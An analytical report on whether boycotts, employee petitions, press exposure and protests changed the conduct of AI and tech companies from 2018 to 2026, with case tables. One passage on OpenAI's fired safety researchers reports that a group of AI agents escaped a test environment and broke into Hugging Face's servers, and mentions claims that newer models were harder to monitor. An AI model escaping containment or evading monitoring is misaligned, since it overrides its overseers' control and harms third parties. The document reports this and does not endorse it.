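Removals of the ChatGPT app were still above the previous year's level in April, but most of the surge had passed within two months. Sensor Tower estimated that removals were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier and 132 percent higher in April, Futurism reported. Part of the increase reflected ChatGPT's growth. Its monthly users were up 168 percent on the year in January and 78 percent in April, according to a Verge report reposted by AIChief. Given that growth, the average user was roughly two to three times as likely to remove the app in March as a year before, but only about 30 percent more likely in April.

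Receipts give the most direct view of paying customers. YipitData followed a panel of people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 and checked whether they still were six months later:

| Paying for at the end of 2025 | People | Still paying for ChatGPT on 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

Among those who had paid for both Claude and ChatGPT, 24.7 percent kept only Claude and 5 percent kept only ChatGPT. A boycott would produce this gap, but so would improvements to Claude. People who pay for two chatbots are probably comparing them, and so are more likely to drop one. The panel may miss some cancellations, which would make ChatGPT's retention look better than it was.

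A mass departure would have been visible. About four in five of the ChatGPT-only subscribers stayed, a loss of around 3.6 percent a month. If that rate applied to all 50 million subscribers, about 1.8 million would leave in an average month, and new ones would replace them. A few hundred thousand protest cancellations could easily go unnoticed among that many departures. Detecting them would require the monthly cancellation rate for the same kinds of customers before and after 27 February, and preferably their reasons for leaving.

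Card payments show that Claude gained paying customers, but not that ChatGPT lost them. Indagari, a firm that analyzes the transactions of about 28 million American consumers, found that Claude's paying customers increased by about 75 percent between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Its March data also showed OpenAI adding paid subscribers rapidly. Anthropic had released popular new features in the same months, including one that lets Claude operate a user's computer.

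The boycott was probably a small part of OpenAI's commercial trouble that spring. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) attributes several missed monthly sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the campaign began. It continued to lose subscribers, but the report does not connect those losses to the Pentagon.

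By December 2026 OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that this total includes business plans, while the February figure did not. Consumer subscriptions may therefore have grown by much less than the two figures suggest. But ChatGPT's weekly users also rose, from 900 million to about 1.2 billion, so the campaign did not stop its growth.

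A consumer boycott also threatens a shrinking share of OpenAI's revenue. Consumers provided about 60 percent of it at the start of 2026, but by August businesses provided more than half, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Business customers could do more damage by leaving, but if they switch suppliers on ethical grounds, it won't show up in app rankings or household receipts. Price seems to matter a great deal to them. In October 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini 2026) cited a report that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts.

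## Contracts with armies, police and immigration agencies: case histories

Campaigners against AI companies' government contracts have relied mainly on the companies' own staff, because a defense ministry won't boycott a company for doing military work. Employees have direct power over the company because they hear about contracts before the public does and can leak documents, refuse a task or resign. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, observes that tech workers' petitions have historically had more effect than petitions from outsiders.

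### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google worked on it through a contractor, ECS Federal, and Google executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Google's role in Project Maven became public in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". The Software Ethics Casebook records that they wanted Google to cancel Maven and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned in May, and more than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter of support. The Intercept published new details of the contract on 31 May. The next day Diane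 Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract in 2019.

Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) report in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a staff rebellion. Greene reportedly admitted at the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Such an admission is good evidence that the pressure worked. Giving up the contract also cost Google little, since even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 percent of the 2018 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

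Google only partly met the second demand. On 7 June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, considered this wording imprecise. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. It also remained free to interpret and change the principles.

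### What the victory was worth

The principles also contributed to Google's decision in October 2018 to drop out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them, and it also lacked some of the required security certifications. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion.

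On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis said that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018. Google also argued that democracies should lead in developing AI (Bloomberg, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025).

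These reasons explain why Google might rewrite the principles, but not why it had to drop the ban on weapons. Two other explanations are at least as plausible. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to military or national security work in 2024, so Google risked losing business to them. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

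Employees tried again in 2026, when Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject the deal, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed it at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

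Google's agreement with the Pentagon lets it use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes wording against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that nothing obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. The agreement also requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. One of the experts, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, thought the terms gave even less protection than OpenAI's Pentagon contract of the same spring.

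In 2018, Google employees got the company out of the Pentagon's Maven program and won a written pledge that lasted six years and eight months. The program continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that works mainly for governments and large businesses, went on to supply the Maven system, which the US military used in its 2026 war against Iran, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Google eventually accepted much broader military work than analyzing drone video. The employees' success probably delayed Google's military work by several years, but had much less effect on the Pentagon's schedule.

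### Google and Project Nimbus

In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract called Project Nimbus. Neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. In October 2021, employees of both companies called for an end to the contract.

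Google has said that its work for the Israeli government is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli ministries, including the defense ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. The materials did not show whether or how the army used them.

On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organizers' count. Google said the fired employees had disrupted colleagues' work and blocked access to offices, while the organizers said some had not taken part.

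Google has not withdrawn from Nimbus, and the contract's value does little to explain why. The entire $1.2 billion would have been less than 0.5 percent of Alphabet's 2021 revenue. To leave, Google would have to break a contract with a government, whereas it left Maven by letting a contract expire.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Microsoft had no such special agreement with Israel, and it gave up part of its work there. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees and outside activists, wanted the company to cut ties with Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. Members interrupted company events in spring 2025, and at least three employees lost their jobs. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that reviews had found no evidence that its Azure cloud service or AI had harmed people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own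 servers.

On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. They based their investigation on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The documents indicated that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cautions that some of this data may have belonged to other units. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the recordings had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

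Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defense ministry. The company's standard terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so it could present the decision as enforcing an existing rule. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at its customer's data.

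The most disruptive protests came after Microsoft had announced the review, so they cannot have caused it, though they may have made it harder to end without a concession. On 20 August police arrested 20 people who had occupied a plaza on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. Six days later seven people, two of them current employees, occupied Smith's office. Smith told reporters that this was "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention", according to GeekWire. Earlier protests had been followed only by the May denial. New evidence, some of it from inside Microsoft, seems to have prompted the review.

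Microsoft had other reasons to act. It may have feared trouble with European regulators because the data was in the Netherlands, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. It also had little money at stake. Microsoft had estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total was $500 million, that was $100 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of the company's annual revenue. In July, 60 investors had also asked for better oversight of customers, but their $80 million of shares was only about 0.002 percent of the company.

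Much of the work continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report from June 2026, confirms that the company still sells the ministry software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation. The Decoder points out that the investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records, not at the stored data. In May the digital rights group EFF had complained that Microsoft had not explained exactly which services it had suspended, and the final report did not make this clear.

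Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. Globes cites estimates that military computing units have since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The concession may therefore have changed who stores the recordings without reducing the surveillance.

Microsoft fired four employees over the August protests, citing serious breaches of company policy, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. The head of its Israeli branch left in May 2026, after an internal investigation into whether the branch had been open with headquarters about the military's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and created an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The protest organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut ties with the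 Israeli military in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### The campaign against ICE contracts

Since 2018 a campaign called No Tech for ICE has pressed technology companies to stop working for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It began while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border.

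In September 2019 Seth Vargo, a former employee of the Seattle software company Chef, learned of the company's contract with ICE and deleted some code that Chef's customers relied on. Chef restored the code within hours, and its chief executive at first defended the contract. Staff objected, and four days after the deletion he announced that Chef would not renew it.

The next month GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, refused its employees' request to drop an ICE contract worth about $200,000. Instead it promised $500,000 to groups that help immigrants. The donation was larger than the contract, so GitHub was not protecting the contract's revenue. It may have worried about its other government customers, or about encouraging further demands.

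Palantir also refused to stop working with ICE, although more than 200 of its employees had written to the chief executive, Alex Karp. Government agencies are among its main customers, so dropping one agency over its policies could cost Palantir much more than one contract. In 2025 ICE gave it another $30 million for software to track migrants.

The campaign revived in January 2026, when federal immigration agents shot and killed people in Minneapolis. Hundreds of tech workers signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE. In February the French consulting company Capgemini said it would sell the American subsidiary that worked for the agency. French politicians and unions had criticized the contract, and the subsidiary brought in only about 0.4 percent of Capgemini's revenue.

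In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner accuses Google of supporting the "immigration enforcement supply chain". In September, protesters raised the issue at OpenAI's developer conference. The conference's audience matters more to OpenAI now that the company depends more on business customers.

### The cases compared

| Case | Demand | Result | Company's explanation | What else could explain the result | State in 2026 |
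|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Cancel the contract and ban warfare technology | No renewal, and a ban on weapons | Damage from the backlash | Little revenue at stake | Ban gone, and Google does classified military work |
| Google, Nimbus | Cancel the contract | None | The work is not aimed at sensitive military uses | Terms that make it hard to leave | Contract continues |
| Google, classified networks | Refuse the contract | None | Democracies should lead in AI | Rivals had signed, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing | Contract in force |
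| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | End all work for the Israeli military | Some services cut off for one unit | Its terms ban mass surveillance | Legal risk in Europe | Other work continues |
| Chef, ICE | End the contract | No renewal | Discussion with employees | A small contract and bad publicity | Chef has had a new owner since 2020 |
| Palantir, ICE | End the contracts | None | Elected governments should set policy | Dependence on government customers | Still works for ICE |

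The cases fit the theory of concession costs fairly well. The companies that made concessions lost little revenue, and most could do so by letting a contract expire or enforcing their own rules. But GitHub and Nimbus show that a company won't necessarily give up a contract because it is small. It may keep one because leaving would break the agreement or because it fears losing other customers. The cases in this section are some of the best-known disputes, so they probably overstate how often staff win anything.

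### The companies' case for government work

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It argues that democracies should lead in AI, which implies that refusing military work could leave them weaker than their rivals. Microsoft defends its work in Israel more specifically, with its president, Brad Smith, saying that the vast majority of it protects the country from cyberattacks, often in coordination with other countries in the region, such as the United Arab Emirates.

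In 2019 Karp argued that elected officials, not technology executives, should make policy. This is a serious objection to letting a few thousand engineers decide what an army may buy. It is weaker when a government keeps secret how it uses the technology, because voters can't judge what they don't know about. It also doesn't follow from Karp's argument that a company must sell. Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers.

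Companies can also argue that if they refuse, another supplier will do the work, and the Maven and Unit 8200 cases tend to confirm this. But this also weakens the claim that a country's defense depends on any one supplier. If Amazon can take over the recordings, Microsoft's withdrawal does little to help Palestinians or harm Israel. A refusal has more effect when rivals are much worse at the work, or when several companies refuse together.

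Almost no AI companies refused Pentagon work in 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could therefore tell staff that refusing would achieve nothing and, now that the government had punished Anthropic, would be dangerous.

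### How employees lost leverage

Tech workers have traditionally relied on their scarcity rather than on unions. If losing an AI specialist cost Google $1 million in recruitment and delayed work, a dozen resignations would have cost $12 million, more than Maven was officially worth at the time. Losing 250 specialists would have cost $250 million, as much as Google hoped to earn from the project in a year.

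Having scarce skills protects employees less when companies are cutting staff. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. She said Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organizing harder. The 4,000 employees who signed in 2018 were almost 5 percent of Alphabet's workforce of roughly 85,000. About 1,000 signed the 2026 letter, or some 0.5 percent of about 190,000. Many of them were AI researchers, who are harder to replace, so employees' influence may not have fallen as much as the share who signed.

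Abdalla's conference paper, the broadest survey of such activism, counts 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft that American newspapers had reported by March 2025. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent, and lawsuits 16 percent. Working conditions, including pay, were the most common cause, at 28 percent, while Palestine and war together accounted for 14 percent. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. The decline may reflect companies' crackdowns, but Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have covered fewer of them.

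Abdalla also argues that successes have become rarer, because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. The cases here support this, though the paper counts actions and does not calculate a success rate. Dismissals make protest riskier for employees, and contract clauses like those in Nimbus make it harder for the company to give in. Staff therefore have much more influence before a contract is signed than after. But many Google employees did not know about the Pentagon negotiations in 2026, according to a researcher quoted by Nolan.

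Abdalla asked current and former tech activists to repeatedly pick the most and least effective tactic from sets of four. They generally thought riskier tactics achieved more. Among kinds of protest, they rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests highest for both risk and effect. Only five people completed the full exercise, and it measured their beliefs rather than the tactics' actual results.

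Abdalla concludes that tech activism needs a radical flank, whose tougher tactics would make moderate demands look reasonable. The Microsoft case only weakly supports this, because the company opened its review before the occupations. Petitions and resignations were enough in the dispute over Maven.

Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI lab DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over its military work, despite having agreed never to criticize the company. Google told the BBC that employees can raise concerns safely and that its policies forbid retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Early in November an executive told staff in Britain, but not elsewhere, that Google would not enforce the ban on criticism against people who had left, Breese reports. This was a real concession, but Google gave up little by making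 it, since suing a former employee over military contracts would have drawn more attention to them.

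## Press exposure of AI products and company conduct: case histories

OpenAI had a harsher ban on criticism than Google's, and dropped it in May 2024, six days after a journalist revealed it. Nobody had campaigned against the ban because few people outside the company knew about it. Cases where a news report comes before any organized demand can sometimes show the effect of publicity without a boycott or petition. But senators, regulators and lawyers read the same reports and may also put pressure on the company, so the exact dates matter.

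### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. According to the central passage, quoted in Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

Chief executive Sam Altman apologized the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published documents that made his claim of ignorance hard to believe, including incorporation papers he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' equity. The papers allowed people 60 days to sign, but OpenAI had given at least two of them only seven. When one employee consulted a lawyer instead of signing, OpenAI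 changed its threat and said it could exclude him from future share sales. Because OpenAI was private and decided when its shares could be sold, exclusion would have made his equity almost useless.

That day OpenAI said it would drop the ban from its exit documents and release former employees from it. It wrote to them on 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee.

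The report is the most likely reason OpenAI suddenly removed the equity provision. It caused an uproar among current employees, who received much of their pay in equity and learned that they could lose it. No regulator had acted. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that staff had noticed the provision about a month earlier, so the company might have removed it anyway. But the provision dated from 2019, and OpenAI was still enforcing seven-day deadlines that spring. OpenAI also gave up little by removing it, because it had never carried out the threat.

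It seems to have lasted, since in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that their brief accused the company of betraying its mission. However, OpenAI said in 2024 only that former employees had always been able to sell their shares and that it didn't expect this to change. It did not promise never to exclude critics from share sales.

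### Chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with children* (2025) revealed an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed passages after Reuters sent questions earlier that month. Meta made this first change before publication, so it could not have been responding to officials' reactions to the story. This is unusually clear evidence that journalists caused a change, although at that point Meta had only deleted some text.

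In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta urging it not to release its chatbots to young people, but Meta went ahead. After the Reuters story, his office complained in a letter that Meta had not revised the rules until they became public. The letter is slightly wrong about the timing, but right that Meta acted because of the exposure.

Meta changed the chatbots themselves later, when it was also under official pressure. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on 25 August. At the end of August, Meta said its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity, which excluded personas such as "Step Mom". According to The Decoder (2025), Meta called these changes interim. In January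 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits before most of the press coverage. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company announced new safety features as the suit became news. More families sued, and in May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI, Meta and five other companies to explain how they protected children. On 28 October senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

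The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The timing suggests that the legal threat mattered more than the coverage, which in a year had produced only warnings, filters and parental controls. The ban cost more than those measures, but the company said that minors made up less than 10 percent of its users. How well the ban works depends on whether the company can tell who is under 18. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

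State lawsuits came too late to explain these changes. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight other states did so in October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had assisted violence and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. Journalists had already reported many such allegations. For example, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the allegation that ChatGPT helped plan the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

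### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began letting users edit any picture posted on the site by asking its chatbot, Grok. People used it to remove clothing from pictures of women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. Grok posted its images publicly, so this time journalists didn't need a leak to report on them.

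| January 2026 | Governments | X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India orders X to act within 72 hours, and French ministers alert prosecutors | |
| 9 | | Limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users, but they remain free in Grok's own app |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Says Grok on X will no longer put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users |
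| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

The first restriction turned the tool into a paid feature, which the British government called insulting to victims. The second, as written, was a real concession. X also said it would block such images in countries where they were illegal, which suggests it was considering the law as well as its reputation.

To test the second restriction, nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people shown had not consented. In the days after the announcement, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests. In late January it still did so for 29 of 43. Grok's public account on X had become stricter, but anyone could make the images privately and then post them. Malaysia had unblocked Grok by the second test, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, both after assurances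 from X.

Users also found other harmful uses for Grok. Atherton lists an incident from 30 January in which X users asked it to restore the blacked-out parts of photographs of women and children in files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok reportedly generated images in response. A rule about revealing clothes would not necessarily prevent such images.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI set out the plan publicly on 27 December, arguing that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

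In early April 2025, more than 50 California nonprofits and labor groups that opposed the plan petitioned the state's attorney general. The twelve former employees filed their court brief on 11 April. Later that month, other former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 5 May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

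The letters may have given the attorneys general arguments and public support, but OpenAI was already negotiating with both offices, which could have taken it to court. Musk's lawsuit was another legal threat. Without this legal pressure, the letters would probably have achieved much less.

Criticism continued while OpenAI and the attorneys general worked out the details of the restructuring. In June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and insider accounts that questioned the company's leadership and commitment to safety (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

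The nonprofit appoints the business's directors and can halt the release of a model through its safety committee. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI made these commitments to the two attorneys general, which makes them harder to drop than promises in a blog post.

The nonprofit gave up its claim to most of the profits OpenAI would make if it became enormously successful. Under the old structure, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, later investors had lower limits, and anything above those limits went to the nonprofit. Now investors have the ordinary shares they wanted, with no limit on their gains, and the nonprofit has only its 26 percent stake. OpenAI conceded formal control to the nonprofit, but that control may mean less than it seems, because nearly the same people sat on both boards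 when the deal closed.

### How often reporting changes anything

Clearview AI kept copying photographs from websites after the press exposed the practice, because stopping would have meant giving up its product. In January 2020 The New York Times revealed that the company had copied three billion photographs without permission to build a face recognition service for the police. European privacy regulators fined the company, and in 2022 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States. By 2024 it said it had more than 50 billion photographs.

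Incident databases can help show how common such successes are. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. Its editors had tagged responses to 48 incidents, or 5 percent. Most of these responses were reactions from victims or lawmakers, or company comments to journalists. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements from the company responsible, and those promised to learn from the incident without explaining what would change.

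Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, found a response in 71 percent of 9,705 entries from three databases. The figure is this high mainly because they counted responses by anyone, including lawsuits, police investigations and denials. They did not check whether companies did what they had announced.

The two percentages suggest that a reaction to a reported harm is common, but a specific commitment by the company responsible is rare. Neither is a success rate. The 5 percent depends on editors who began tagging responses only in 2023. The 71 percent comes from one article per entry, usually the first, which would miss a concession made months later.

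One reason is that many harms have no company that publicity could embarrass. In an earlier roundup by Atherton, the largest group of new incidents, 22 of 109, was scams that used faked voices and videos. Another is that big companies can ignore bad press. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and found that harmed users seemed to have little power to hold the company to account. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a parked fire truck in Indiana in December 2019 and a woman died. Tesla didn't recall cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings until December 2023, when it recalled about two million after a federal investigation of more than two years.

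### Reporters need insiders

Former employees gave Vox the exit documents, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules, and the Guardian's investigation of Unit 8200 relied on leaked Microsoft files. Discouraging staff from talking to outsiders can therefore reduce bad press, whether or not the company intends it to.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was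 his job.

Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers said that the third researcher, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor.

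OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

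The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what someone shared. But OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so their former colleagues cannot tell which conversations are safe. This uncertainty could do more to deter them from talking than a strict but clear rule would.

Congress also relies on what insiders tell reporters. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers over safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that their letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from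 one of the lawmakers in August without mentioning those warnings.

### Cheap changes and legal threats

| Change | Official or legal pressure beforehand | Cost to the company | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its ban on criticism | None known | Almost none | Former employees criticize it openly |
| Meta deletes passages from its chatbot rules | None over the document | Almost none | Stricter rules followed |
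| Meta limits teenagers' chats | Senate investigation and a letter from 44 attorneys general | Some use by teenagers | Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits, FTC inquiry and a Senate bill | Less than 10 percent of users | Depends on age checks |
| X restricts Grok's images | Two national blocks and several investigations | Some use of a popular feature | Reporters could still make the images |
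| OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in control | Two attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit | Some limits on investors' power | Commitments to two states |

Companies responded to publicity fastest when they only had to delete or rewrite a few lines. They made more expensive changes after officials or courts became involved. The press still contributed to some of those changes. The Reuters report, for example, prompted the Senate investigation of Meta.

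How long a change lasts seems to depend partly on how easily outsiders can detect a breach. If OpenAI threatened a former employee's equity again, that person would know at once and could show a reporter the letter. The attorneys general can monitor the restructuring. X's promise about Grok was harder to keep because it required filters that worked even when users tried to get around them. Reporters could test those filters within days, but X had not fixed them two weeks later.

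## Protests against frontier AI development and data centers

Some campaigners want frontier AI companies to stop developing more powerful models. Developing these models is the companies' main business, so the theory of concession costs predicts that they will refuse. So far, no company has slowed its development because of a protest, though some executives have said they might pause if their rivals did. Opponents of data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have been much more successful.

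### From a conditional pause to a permanent ban

PauseAI wants companies to halt development of the most powerful models until someone can show that continuing is safe. It holds lawful demonstrations, and its code of conduct forbids violence and lawbreaking. Two activists who met through the group, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, thought this approach too cautious and helped found Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI demands a permanent, binding international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most mental tasks) and on anything more capable. Its members have blocked OpenAI's front door several times, according to Morgan (2026).

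Stop The AI Race wants the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others do. The writer Robin Sloan joined one of its marches because the demand was clear and a company could conceivably meet it (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched Irreplaceable, which wants a freeze on development while Congress writes rules.

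### The protests, 2025 and 2026

| Protest | Demand | Turnout | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, September 2025 | End the race to general AI | A handful | Business and technology press |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | Conditional pause | Dozens, or up to about 200 | Local television |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | Conditional pause | Low hundreds | Local press |
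| OpenAI's Washington office, 10 August 2026 | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | More than 30 | Technology press |
| "Freeze AI Now", 20 October 2026 | Freeze, and rules from Congress | About two dozen at OpenAI, with rallies in 50 cities and campuses | Public radio |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, from 23 November 2026 | Stop self-improving AI, or meet another condition | One, then two | Technology and local press |

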